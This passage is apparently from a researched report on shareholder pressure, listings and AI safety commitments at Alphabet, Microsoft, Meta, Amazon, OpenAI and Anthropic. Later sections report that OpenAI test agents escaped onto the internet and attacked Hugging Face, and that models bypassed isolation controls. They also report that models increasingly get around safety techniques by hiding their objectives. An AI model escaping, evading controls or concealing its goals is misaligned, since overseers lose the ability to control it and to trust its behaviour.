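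Alphabet's lawyer, Boris Feldman, told Lin in July that the committee was "a hundred percent this lawsuit", according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Transcript of Proceedings* (2025). Both sides had reason to exaggerate, since Feldman wanted her to approve the settlement and the funds' lawyers hoped for fees of about $80 million. But both described the committee as the hardest part of the negotiation, and the funds' lawyer said they had argued about it for a year and a half. Alphabet probably wouldn't have fought the committee for so long if it had already wanted one.

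Lin was more skeptical about the rest of the settlement. Alphabet began centralizing its compliance work in 2022, after the dispute began, but several governments were also investigating the company at the time, and she thought the investigations were the more likely cause. She also asked how much of the promised $500 million over ten years was new. Scott+Scott, the funds' law firm, described it as nearly four times what Alphabet had spent on the program in the previous three years, but that compares ten years of spending with three. The commitment averages $50 million a year, compared with an average of $43 million a year from 2022 to 2024 and $78 million in 2024 alone. Feldman said the new money would cover more than the old program did, but Lin concluded that it was not necessarily a big increase.

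Shareholders had already tried to get a committee like this by voting. In 2023 they proposed a risk oversight committee, and Investor Alliance for Human Rights' *Establish a Risk Oversight Committee* (2023) shows that AI was among their concerns. The proposal won 8.40 per cent of the vote (ICCR, 2023). A year later another proposal, published by Investor Alliance for Human Rights (2024), sought explicit board oversight of AI. Neither vote produced a committee, and shareholders eventually got one through a lawsuit about breaking the law.

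It is less clear whether the committee covers AI. The charter in Alphabet's *Risk and Compliance Committee* doesn't mention AI, human rights or Google DeepMind's safety framework. It covers the company's main "legal, policy, reputational and operational risks" and its compliance with the law. The board told shareholders that this included AI "as needed" (Alphabet, 2026). But the charter excludes risks that the full board oversees directly, and the board also told shareholders that the full board oversees AI. The committee could therefore leave most questions about AI to the full board.

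It would have more trouble doing so with legal duties. Under California's SB 53, checking that Google follows its safety framework is part of checking that Alphabet obeys the law. The committee must also review the risk disclosures in the 10-K, including the AI risk factor, and must meet at least four times a year and keep minutes. The minutes are among the few records that shareholders can still demand under Delaware's narrower inspection rules, and they might help a future plaintiff more than the committee has helped investors so far.

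The funds' lawyer complained that the audit committee worried more about financial figures than about compliance. The same three directors now sit on both the audit committee and the compliance committee, so Alphabet has given compliance a separate agenda without bringing in anyone new to oversee it.

The committee will probably last. The court keeps the power to enforce the settlement, and Feldman said Alphabet took five years to nearly meet an earlier commitment to spend $310 million over ten. But removing the human rights duty was a loss for investors worried about AI risks. SHARE (2026), a Canadian group that represents institutional investors, says the removal left no committee clearly responsible for those risks. The board replies that all the directors are responsible for them. The lawsuit therefore produced a committee that might look at AI, but Alphabet removed an explicit human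 rights duty at about the same time.

### Microsoft and the Israeli military

In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some cloud and AI services to a unit of the Israeli military. Several groups had been pressing the company over its Israeli contracts, and the order of events helps to distinguish their influence.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | The Associated Press reports on the Israeli military's use of Microsoft technology |
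| 15 May 2025 | Microsoft announces that a review found no evidence of harm or of broken terms |
| 1 July 2025 | At least 60 shareholders file a proposal on Microsoft's human rights checks |
| 6 August 2025 | The Guardian reports that the military is storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud |
| 15 August 2025 | Microsoft announces a second review |
| 25 September 2025 | Microsoft announces the cut in services |
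| 5 November 2025 | Microsoft tells shareholders about new checks and a way for staff to report concerns |
| 5 December 2025 | The proposal wins about a quarter of the vote |
| 4 June 2026 | Microsoft ends the inquiry and announces further changes |

The cut fails the first condition because shareholders had asked Microsoft for a report, not to drop a customer. AFSC's *Unprecedented investor action demands Microsoft answer for reported involvement in Gaza genocide* (2025) records that they filed their proposal before the decision. But Microsoft announced nothing in the next five weeks. It opened a new review nine days after The Guardian's article and cut the services within two months of publication.

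Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, also credited The Guardian in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*. He thanked the newspaper and explained that its sources had information Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments to customers. He was writing to employees and acknowledged that many of them cared about the subject, but he did not mention shareholders.

Employees have a better claim than shareholders to having changed Microsoft's conduct, but a weaker one than the press. They had been raising the risk since 2024, according to Investor Advocates for Social Justice. Microsoft (2025) named their concerns, along with the public's, as a reason for its first review, and Fortune reported the same explanation. That review cleared the company, and IHRB's *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* suggests this may be because the staff in Israel who knew most withheld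 what they knew. Employee pressure led Microsoft to investigate, but it learned where to look from the newspaper's evidence. A dozen employees were fired or arrested after demonstrations, according to The New Arab, so the company was not simply giving in to protesters.

An AI developer's board could have the same problem with a safety test. If the few people who ran it don't report a bad result, an outside review may find nothing until one of them talks to a journalist.

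The evidence that shareholders influenced Microsoft is stronger for some of the later changes. Microsoft's *Additional Proxy Materials (DEFA14A)* (2025), filed a month before the vote, described a new portal for employees' concerns and stronger human rights checks. These were close to the subject of the proposal, and the timing suggests that Microsoft wanted to win votes. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, published after the vote, listed shareholders among those who had raised concerns, unlike the statements of May and September 2025.

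The further changes include tighter checks before Microsoft signs national security contracts and a review of how it manages staff with foreign security clearances (Davies and Abraham, *Microsoft to tighten human rights measures after inquiry*, The Guardian, 2026). Some came from suggestions by Covington & Burling, the law firm Microsoft hired because of The Guardian's first report, so the company might well have made them without the shareholders. The shareholders deserve part of the credit for these changes and very little for the cut in services.

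The cut seems to have lasted, but it may not have stopped the surveillance. Microsoft cited press reports that the military planned to move the data to a competitor's cloud. Investor Advocates for Social Justice says the military still had at least 635 active subscriptions with Microsoft, and criticizes the new measures for having no deadlines. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* notes that the investigators never examined the stored data.

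Microsoft's shareholders have still not received the report they asked for, and IPJC (2026), a Catholic social justice organization, published a new version of the proposal for this year's meeting. A similar earlier proposal, for an independent report on government and defense customers, won 20.43 per cent of the vote, according to PRI's *Defense Customer Use of Microsoft Technology*. Microsoft might have found the problem sooner if it had agreed to that request, although an outside firm helped with the review that missed the problem in 2025.

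### Proposals withdrawn in return for a promise

Shareholders sometimes withdraw a proposal because the company has agreed to all or part of it. These deals never appear in voting results, so a reader who looks only at votes will underestimate what shareholders achieve.

The best AI example at the four companies is also from Microsoft. In 2021 faith-based investors filed a shareholder proposal asking it to examine the human rights effects of its government contracts, and withdrew the proposal when the company agreed to commission an independent assessment. The law firm Foley Hoag carried out the assessment, which covered the cloud and AI products that Microsoft licensed to US police and immigration agencies. Microsoft published the result in 2023.

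This easily meets the first two conditions. Employees had been protesting against Microsoft's work for the immigration service since 2018, but they mostly wanted the company to end the contract, so their protests don't explain why it commissioned an assessment instead. The investors got the document they had asked for, but it does not seem to have made Microsoft more reluctant to do business with the agency. Investor Advocates for Social Justice cites reports that the immigration service tripled its reliance on Microsoft's cloud in the second half of 2025.

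Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft seem to have no similar public deal over a safety framework. Shareholders withdrew three of the proposals that Amazon tried to exclude in 2025, but a withdrawal alone is not evidence that the company conceded anything, because some shareholders withdraw when they expect to lose the argument over exclusion.

The AFL-CIO submitted shareholder proposals asking both Apple and Disney for a report on AI. Disney failed to get the proposal excluded, but its shareholders never voted on it, so the AFL-CIO presumably withdrew it. If Disney agreed to anything in return, the terms don't seem to be public. Apple's shareholders voted in February 2024, and 37.5 per cent supported the proposal. That June, Apple published four principles for responsible AI. They partly match the request, but Apple released them with its first major set of generative AI features, and a company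 launching such features would probably have published similar principles anyway.

### How often boards act on advisory votes

Boards often don't implement shareholder proposals, even when a majority of votes support them. Ertimur, Ferri and Stubben, in *Board of Directors' Responsiveness to Shareholders* (2010), followed 620 proposals that won majority support between 1997 and 2004. Boards implemented about 31 per cent of them overall, and more than 40 per cent by the end of the period. Outside directors who implemented one were about a fifth less likely to lose their seats, so they had some personal incentive to comply. Nearly all of these proposals concerned corporate governance, such as takeover defenses, where a board can comply by changing a bylaw.

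Microsoft has acted on a majority vote about its conduct. In November 2021 about 78 per cent of votes supported a proposal for a report on how well its sexual harassment policies worked. The board announced an outside review in January 2022 and published the findings that November. No AI proposal at the four companies has come close to that level of support.

The most popular proposals may be those that boards were readiest to accept, so simply comparing winning proposals with losing ones would be misleading. Cuñat, Gine and Guadalupe, in *The Vote Is Cast* (2012), therefore compared governance proposals that only just passed with ones that only just failed. They found that a narrow pass raised the share price on the day by 1.3 per cent, as mentioned earlier, which suggests that investors expected boards to treat 51 per cent of the vote very differently from 49. But the two groups may not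 be as similar as the method requires. Bach and Metzger, in *How Close Are Close Shareholder Votes?* (2019), found that management wins a suspiciously large share of the closest votes. Companies can follow the count as it comes in and lobby large shareholders, and they would probably not do this unless a majority made a difference.

The evidence on votes of 20 to 40 per cent is thinner and more indirect. The most relevant figures come from the advisory votes US companies must hold on executive pay. Ertimur, Ferri and Oesch studied the first year of these votes, 2011, in *Shareholder Votes and Proxy Advisors* (2013). When the proxy adviser ISS recommended voting against a pay plan, opposition was about 25 percentage points higher, though a majority usually still voted in favor. More than half of the companies that faced such a protest responded by talking to investors and changing the plan.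 So a large minority can influence a board, at least when it is objecting to something the board proposed and the directors responsible soon face re-election.

*Shareholder Activism on Sustainability Issues* (Grewal, Serafeim and Yoon, 2016) examined 2,665 social and environmental shareholder proposals. Companies tended to improve their ratings on the subject of a proposal after receiving it, although almost none of the proposals won a majority. This is encouraging for AI campaigners, but a company may attract a proposal on a subject that is already becoming more important to it. Ratings also partly measure disclosure, so a company could improve its rating by reporting more on AI without testing its models more carefully.

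Rules and voting policies can put pressure on a company to respond to a minority vote. Under Britain's corporate governance code, a company should explain how it will respond when at least 20 per cent of votes go against the board's recommendation, and publish an update within six months. The US has no such rule. Since 2025, Glass Lewis has expected boards to respond to shareholder proposals that win more than about 30 per cent. Of the AI votes at the four companies, only Microsoft's 2024 votes on training data and on data centers abroad reached the Glass Lewis threshold.

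The training data vote may be the best place to look for an effect. Support fell from 36 to 13 per cent the next year, perhaps because Microsoft had given investors most of what they wanted, though the other reasons discussed earlier could also explain the fall. One way to check would be to compare what Microsoft disclosed about training data before and after December 2024.

### What a vote can tell a board

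An advisory vote doesn't force a board to act, but it could still inform the board, since thousands of investors may together know something the directors don't. Levit and Malenko's *Nonbinding Voting for Shareholder Proposals* (2011) shows why the vote can fail to convey that information when managers and shareholders want different things.

Suppose a company has 100 equal shareholders. Each has a hint, which may be wrong, about whether its safety testing is adequate. All of them would want an independent audit if most of the hints were bad. The chief executive dislikes audits and will order one only if at least 80 shareholders vote for it. A single vote matters only when exactly 79 of the others have voted yes. If those 79 voted according to their hints, the case for an audit is already overwhelming, so even a shareholder with a reassuring hint should vote yes. But if all the shareholders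 reason this way, they vote yes whatever their hints, and the chief executive learns nothing from the result and has no reason to act on it.

If a simple majority could order the audit in a binding vote, this problem would mostly disappear, because shareholders would no longer have to compensate for the chief executive's bias. Levit and Malenko also find that an activist investor who can threaten the manager's job makes the vote more informative only if the activist's interests differ substantially from those of other shareholders.

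Real shareholders are not this strategic, and most of them vote no on AI proposals. They also don't usually have private information about safety tests, which the company's staff know far more about. A board can learn from their votes how many investors are unhappy enough to say so and might oppose a director next year. That warning matters little at Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg's votes protect the directors he supports.

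### Private talks, votes against directors and selling

Large investors often prefer to raise concerns privately. In *Active Ownership* (2015), Dimson, Karakaş and Li studied 2,152 such approaches that one big asset manager made to American companies between 1999 and 2009 about social, environmental and governance issues. The manager achieved its aim in 18 per cent of them. That figure is based on the manager's own records, and outsiders can seldom check such claims because neither side publishes what it said.

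The biggest shareholders have also become more careful about making demands. In February 2025 SEC staff warned that an investor with more than 5 per cent of a company could lose access to a simpler disclosure form if it pressed for changes by threatening to vote against directors. BlackRock and Vanguard briefly suspended their meetings with companies. They can still ask Microsoft how it tests its models, but they have a legal reason not to threaten a vote against directors if they dislike the answer. There seems to be no public case of private talks alone leading one of the four companies to strengthen a safety commitment.

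Voting against directors has a better record outside AI. Del Guercio, Seery and Woidtke (2008), in *Do Boards Pay Attention When Institutional Investor Activists "Just Vote No"?*, found that companies facing campaigns to vote against directors became more likely to replace their chief executives, even though the campaigns rarely removed a director.

Investors have barely used their power to vote against directors over AI. Amazon's directors each won at least 90 per cent of the vote in 2026, despite the campaign over excluded proposals. At Alphabet, Roger Ferguson chairs both the audit committee and the new risk committee, so investors angry about the loss of human rights oversight had the clearest reason to vote against him. He won 98.5 per cent, according to *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting*. John Hennessy, who chairs the governance committee, had the lowest support of any director, at 85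 per cent, but that was higher than the year before. Some investors may have objected to the change to the charters, but few voted against directors because of it.

Selling shares has probably changed companies' conduct less than any other form of shareholder pressure. When one investor sells, another buys, and the company loses money only if the price falls far enough to make raising capital more expensive. *The Impact of Impact Investing* (Berk and van Binsbergen, 2021) estimates that existing ethical funds raise the cost of capital of the companies they avoid by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. An increase that small would have little effect on the AI developers with the most cash.

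In 2024 the Norwegian asset manager Storebrand sold its stake of about $24 million in Palantir, a listed data and AI company, because of the company's work for Israel. Palantir continued that work, and its share price roughly quadrupled over the next year. An investor who sells also gives up the right to vote. Shareholders later proposed a human rights assessment at Palantir, and 56 per cent of investors other than insiders supported it, according to one of the proposal's filers, quoted by Investor Advocates for Social Justice.

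## Comparing how listed and private developers kept their commitments

On most measures, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, which are listed, have kept their AI safety commitments no better than private developers have. If a stock market listing holds companies to such commitments, they should have done better. The closest comparison is with OpenAI, xAI before SpaceX bought it in February 2026, and Anthropic before its shares began trading that November. All seven companies signed the Seoul commitments and published safety frameworks.

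### What a fair comparison needs

Counting broken promises would favor whichever company promised least. Microsoft would break its commitments if it kept training a dangerous model, but Amazon would not, because Amazon's framework covers only deployment.

Some promises also require nothing of a company until it has a very capable model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have usually been the first to build models that approach the danger thresholds in their frameworks, so they have had more opportunities than Amazon to break such promises.

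Journalists and researchers watch OpenAI much more closely than Amazon, and the best-known AI safety scorecard does not grade Amazon or Microsoft. If nobody has reported a broken promise at Amazon, the reason may only be that nobody has looked for one.

Finally, the two groups are not independent. Microsoft owns roughly a quarter of OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested billions of dollars in Anthropic. Stock market pressure, whether for caution or for speed, could reach the private developers through these investors.

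### What the scorecards show

Three studies score most of these companies, though they measure different things.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, come closest to measuring whether companies kept their promises. They turned the 2023 White House pledges into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had outsiders attack its models to find flaws. Two researchers separately answered each question for 16 companies, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed 76 per cent of the time and settled their disagreements by discussion.

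*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) measured how strict the promises were, not whether companies kept them. It scored 12 safety frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A firm commitment scored higher than a statement that the company "may consider" something.

The newest scorecard is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. The institute collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, partly from a questionnaire that five of them answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance. The scale runs from 0 to 4.3, and a C is worth 2.0.

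| Company | White House pledges (end of 2024) | Strictness of framework (2025) | AI Safety Index (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet (Google) | 77% | 20% | 2.01 |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | 1.32 |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | Not graded |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% | Not graded |
| **Listed average** | **71%** | **19%** | **1.67** |
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | 2.28 |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | 2.66 |
| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | 0.65 |
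| **Private average** | **82%** | **28%** | **1.86** |

The private average is higher in every column, but it depends on which companies it includes. Inflection, the third private company to make the White House pledges in July 2023, scored only 37 per cent. Including it would lower the private average from 82 to 67 per cent, below the listed average. There is a case for leaving it out, since Microsoft hired away most of its staff in March 2024, but a result that depends on one small company isn't very reliable.

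The difference disappears when more companies are compared. Of the 16 companies that Wang and colleagues scored, ten were listed, including Apple, IBM and Nvidia, and six were private. Both groups averaged 53.3 per cent. The difference in the index also nearly disappears when the other four companies it covers are included. Adding Alibaba and Z.ai lowers the listed average to 1.27, and adding DeepSeek and Mistral lowers the private average to 1.28.

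Even a perfect split between listed and private companies among the original seven would have been weak evidence that listing matters. OpenAI and Anthropic, both private, took the top two places among the six companies with a White House score. If listing made no difference and the six had finished in random order, the two private companies would have taken those places one time in 15. In the index, the gap between Anthropic and xAI, both private, is about ten times the gap between the listed and private averages.

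Membership of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group, predicts the scores better than a stock market listing does. Wang and colleagues found that the forum's six members (the four listed companies plus OpenAI and Anthropic) averaged 74 per cent, while the other ten companies averaged 41 per cent. Being a leading developer of advanced models therefore seems to matter much more than being listed, although companies that already took safety seriously may have been more likely to join the forum.

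The listed companies trailed OpenAI and Anthropic by the most on the pledge to attack their own models in search of dangerous flaws. The two private companies met all three of the researchers' criteria for this pledge. The four listed companies met half on average, and none of the four had published evidence of covering every risk the pledge named. They may have done more testing than they disclosed, but Wang and colleagues gave no credit for unpublished work. Future of Life Institute staff likewise had to assume that companies' official reports were truthful.

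### Who published a framework?

Listed companies did better than private ones on one simple measure, publishing the safety framework they had promised in Seoul. Twenty companies eventually made that promise. The developers that METR counted as having published a framework by December 2025 include six of the eight listed signatories and six of the 12 private ones.

IBM and Samsung are the two listed companies missing from METR's list, but their record may be better than their absence suggests. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) also counts eight signatories that failed to publish, but Stelling and colleagues name only six, all private at the time. Several of the six are small, and three are Chinese companies that face different pressures. Listed companies also tend to be larger and have more lawyers and policy staff, so they can more easily produce a document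 on time.

The companies had also promised more than publishing a framework. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, tracked all the Seoul commitments and reported in February 2025 that most of the original 16 signatories had fallen short on at least one component. It named Meta, which is listed, and Mistral and xAI, which were private. The tracker seems to have no 2026 edition, but the July 2026 index records progress by company. It describes Anthropic's and Meta's frameworks as substantially implemented, and OpenAI, Google and xAI as still working on theirs. Its assessment of Anthropic relied on the company's own answers to the questionnaire, so it is not independent.

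### Late safety reports

In 2025, Google, OpenAI and xAI each released an important model without the safety documentation that outsiders expected. The three cases are similar enough to compare directly.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025. It had promised the White House that it would publish reports on all significant new models, but it did not publish the first safety document for this one, a short model card, until 16 April. Google said it considered the release experimental, although the public could already use the model. That August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul commitments.

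xAI was slower. It released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published a model card about six weeks later, although it had undertaken to share the results of its safety tests. Stelling and colleagues also note that Grok 4's results on cyberattack tests exceeded thresholds in a draft of xAI's framework. The final version, published in August, no longer contained those thresholds. OpenAI published no separate safety report for GPT-4.1, which it released in April 2025, because it did not consider the model advanced enough to need one.

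Google therefore fixed the problem faster than xAI, but the episode does not seem to have led to any securities suit. Anyone could see from the start that the model card was missing, as with a missing preparedness report at Meta.

Shareholders also could not have voted on the delay until June 2026, more than 14 months after Google released the model. The deadline to submit proposals for Alphabet's June 2025 meeting had passed in December 2024, three months before the release. None of the proposals on the 2026 ballot mentioned the company's safety reports, and neither did the AI risk factor in Alphabet's 10-K for 2025.

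### Retreats from promises to pause

The most important change in these companies' commitments affected listed and private developers alike. The July index's reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause on their own if a model became too dangerous. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described this as a voluntary system eroding before governments had built a lasting replacement.

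Anthropic's retreat attracted the most attention because its promise had been the clearest. Since 2023 it had promised to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. In February 2026 it replaced this with a policy of considering a pause, depending partly on what competitors were doing. One reviewer for the index thought this had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

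Anthropic did not have to explain the change in an SEC filing or put it to a shareholder vote. Less than two weeks earlier, it had announced raising $30 billion from private investors. Those investors could have sued if Anthropic had misled them about its plans, but no such suit seems to be public. They may well have welcomed the change, because a pause would have delayed the products they were funding.

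Meta, which is listed, made a similar change two months later. Under its 2025 framework, Meta would stop developing a model that reached the highest risk category if it could not reduce the risk. Under the April 2026 version, it can continue development if it considers the catastrophic risks acceptable. This was a smaller change than Anthropic's, since Meta had always judged for itself whether it had reduced the risk enough. But the reviewers also criticized the new version for keeping its thresholds secret and giving the board no power over releases.

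Meta's new framework does add some promises. One is to publish a specification of how each frontier model is meant to behave, including whether it will accept being shut down. When the institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, Meta had not published a detailed specification for Muse Spark, the model the reviewers assessed. The promise has no firm deadline, so this is a delay rather than a clear breach.

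Meta's shareholders met in May 2026, weeks after the rewrite, but the deadline for proposals had passed months earlier. A proposal about the rewrite could not reach a vote until the 2027 meeting, and perhaps not then if the SEC abolishes Rule 14a-8. Shareholders could have protested by voting against directors, but Mark Zuckerberg's votes protect the directors. A securities suit over the change would be difficult because Meta announced the new policy openly.

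OpenAI's framework now lets it adjust its safeguards in response to what competitors do, and the reviewers judged that Google DeepMind had in effect dropped the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework. Two listed and two private developers have therefore loosened their commitments, and any objections from investors in the listed companies did not prevent this.

Microsoft still promises to pause if it can't sufficiently reduce a risk. That might be a point in favor of listed companies, but Microsoft has been able to rely on OpenAI's models for many of its products, so a pause in its own research would harm Microsoft less than a pause would harm OpenAI.

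### Laws that apply to both groups

Several laws now turn parts of these voluntary promises into legal duties, whether or not a company is listed.

| Law | In force | Main requirement | Maximum penalty | Enforcement by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Publish and follow a safety framework, and make no false statements about it | $1 million per violation | No public case apparent |
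| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Similar, with faster reporting of incidents | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations | Not yet in force |
| EU AI Act | Duties from August 2025; fines from August 2026 | Assess and reduce serious risks from the most capable models | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | No public fine apparent |
| California's Unfair Competition Law | Long established | No unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices | $2,500 per violation | Suit against OpenAI, November 2026 |

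Besides requiring a framework, SB 53 bans developers of frontier models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models or how they manage those risks. For the largest developers, the ban also covers statements about whether they are following their own frameworks. The law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

These provisions fill much of the gap that securities law leaves. If Google lied about a safety test, California could seek a penalty whether or not the share price moved, and it could do the same to OpenAI or xAI. But only the Attorney General can enforce the provisions, so shareholders and users have to persuade the state to act.

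One early accusation shows how much still depends on the wording of a company's framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards its framework required for models with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only if the model could also act autonomously for long periods, but admitted the text was ambiguous. California does not seem to have brought a case over the release.

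Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the authorities, within 15 days in California and 72 hours under the New York law. Both states require a report within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if someone dies or is injured, although a model deceiving its developer to get around controls can count separately if it substantially increases catastrophic risk.

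The European rules have much larger penalties. A fine of three per cent of Alphabet's 2024 revenue would be about $10.5 billion, more than 10,000 times the maximum for one violation of SB 53. Companies can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI signed the whole code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta, a listed company, was the only one of the seven to sign none of it, but it still has to obey the law.

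### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI, a private developer, over its safety assurances. The case arose from an incident in July, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face said the agents gained access to five customer datasets.

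The state's case is partly about broken promises. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight, but that it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped, broke its own internal policies, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) also reports that the suit accuses OpenAI of deceptive safety claims. These allegations remain unproven. OpenAI had acknowledged in August that its models bypassed controls meant to isolate them, and said it was strengthening its safeguards.

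The complaint's title page cites the Unfair Competition Law and the law of public nuisance, but not SB 53. SB 53's narrow definition of an incident may be one reason, since nobody seems to have been hurt. The state may also have wanted remedies beyond a fine. It is asking the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices, return money it obtained improperly and give up any resulting profits.

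The size of the fines depends on how the court counts violations. California can ask for $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. The total would be $400,000 if the court counted each of 80 incidents once, but it could be $5 billion if the court counted a million misled Californians.

Xinhua reports that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators that it lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If this allegation concerned a listed company, investors might argue that the lower figure was a half-truth, though they would still have to prove intent and a loss.

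The state also acted faster than shareholders could have. It announced an investigation in September, served a subpoena at the end of that month and sued about four months after the attack. At Alphabet or Meta, a shareholder who wanted a vote on a similar July incident would have had to wait until the following May or June.

### Other explanations for the pattern

Since listing explains so little of the difference between these companies, something else must explain why Anthropic and OpenAI score well and xAI badly.

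The companies' missions may explain the difference. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which allows its directors to weigh a public purpose against profit, and a nonprofit foundation controls OpenAI. xAI had given up its benefit corporation status by May 2024. In the index's governance category, Anthropic received a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C-, Meta a D+ and xAI an F. Company structure fits the overall ranking much better than listing does, though some of the match is automatic because the reviewers also graded structure.

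However, Anthropic did not maintain its promise to pause, despite its safety mission. The company argued that if it alone stopped, it would leave the field to less careful developers. A company that believes it is the responsible one can always make this argument, and its mission may make its own staff more likely to accept it.

Employees may have more influence than shareholders because they know what the company is doing and can leave. Anthropic and OpenAI are the only companies in the index that have published a whistleblower policy. California's complaint quotes a warning from current and former OpenAI employees that rapid progress could lead to an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

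Listing could help employees to speak out. Until 2024, departing OpenAI staff risked losing their vested equity if they refused to sign an exit agreement that barred them from criticizing the company. An employee of a listed company can usually sell vested shares on the market before criticizing it. Federal law also gives employees of listed companies special protection when they report fraud against shareholders. But the reviewers marked down Meta, a listed company, for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent, so a listing does not guarantee that staff can criticize their employer.

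The companies' businesses also differ. Meta long let anyone download its main models, so it had less reason to publish plans for protecting their weights, and it scored zero on that White House pledge. Leaving that pledge out for all six companies narrows the gap between the listed and private averages from 11 percentage points to eight. Anthropic earns most of its money from business customers, who may pay more for a model they consider safe, while Meta earns most of its money from advertisers, few of whom are likely to ask how it tests its models for biological weapons risks.

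Regulation helps explain why the two groups behave alike. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached. Fortune (2025) reported that the institute's president, Max Tegmark, blamed a lack of regulation for the companies' poor grades in the previous edition of its assessment. Both can be true because the new laws require companies to describe how they manage risk but mostly let them decide how much risk to accept.

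The laws may encourage companies to promise less, because they must follow the frameworks they publish, just as fear of securities suits gives them a reason to be vague. Anthropic already publishes a separate compliance framework for California's law alongside its older voluntary policy, which Stelling and colleagues considered more comprehensive. Readers have to check both documents to find out which of its promises California can enforce.

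Competition is the most convincing explanation for the retreat from pausing, because it affected all four developers at about the same time. Reviewers for the index complained that the frameworks do not require strict application "when competitors do not apply similar practices". The leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have since said they could support a pause only if other major developers, including Chinese ones, stopped at the same time under terms everyone could verify. Shareholders of one company can't bring about such a pause, even if they win a vote.

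## What changed when SpaceX and Anthropic went public

The SpaceX and Anthropic listings allow a different kind of test, a comparison of each company before and after it went public. Each company had the same founders, staff and mission on its first day of trading as on the day before. If either suddenly began to disclose more about AI risk or to keep its safety commitments better, the listing would be a likely cause.

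The clearest change so far is in disclosure. On 10 November 2026, nine days before its shares began trading, Anthropic told investors in an amendment to its S-1 that it had met one of the danger thresholds in its own safety framework. It apparently did not announce this anywhere else.

### Stricter liability for an S-1

Unlike the fraud claims described earlier, a claim under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 doesn't require investors to prove intent. If an S-1 contains a material false statement when it takes effect, or leaves out a material fact that the rules required, anyone who bought shares sold under it can sue the company. They normally don't have to show that they read the document. An honest mistake is not a defense, but the company can reduce the damages by proving that something else caused the share price to fall.

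Directors and underwriting banks are also liable unless they can show they investigated with reasonable care. Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, two of Anthropic's underwriters, therefore had a financial reason to ask whether its statements about safety were true.

Two of the defenses described earlier are also weaker here. The statutory protection for forecasts does not cover initial public offerings, although courts apply a similar doctrine of their own. Silence is riskier because Section 11 covers pure omissions.

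Suppose Anthropic had said in its S-1 that it tested every model for biological weapons risks before release, but staff had mistakenly skipped one test. If Alphabet had made the same claim in its 10-K and been sued for fraud, it could argue that its executives didn't know about the skipped test. Anthropic could not use that defense in a suit under Section 11.

Investors can't recover more than the price at which the shares were first sold, so the most Anthropic could owe them in theory is the $81.3 billion it raised. That is more than 80,000 times the maximum penalty for one violation of California's SB 53.

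The liability is narrower in practice. Investors can claim only for a fall below the offering price, and Anthropic's shares jumped on their first day. The Supreme Court confirmed in *Slack v. Pirani* (2023) that investors must also show their shares came from the offering, which becomes difficult once insiders start selling older shares. The final deadline for suing is three years after the offering.

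The biggest limit is that courts judge an S-1's accuracy as of the date it took effect. If Anthropic described its safety policy accurately in November 2026 and abandons it in 2027, investors will have no claim under Section 11.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic submitted a draft S-1 confidentially on 1 June 2026, published the document on 26 October, and amended it on 2 and 10 November. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that about 94 of the S-1's roughly 300 pages describe threats to the business. SpaceX's risk factors take up 38 pages and Alphabet's about 15.

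The AI warnings are also much more specific than Alphabet's. Anthropic wrote that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and acknowledged that some of its own people share this concern. It warned that increasingly autonomous systems could cause large-scale harm without human involvement. It added that its models were getting better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, and that its ability to measure whether they were behaving as intended "may decline as a result".

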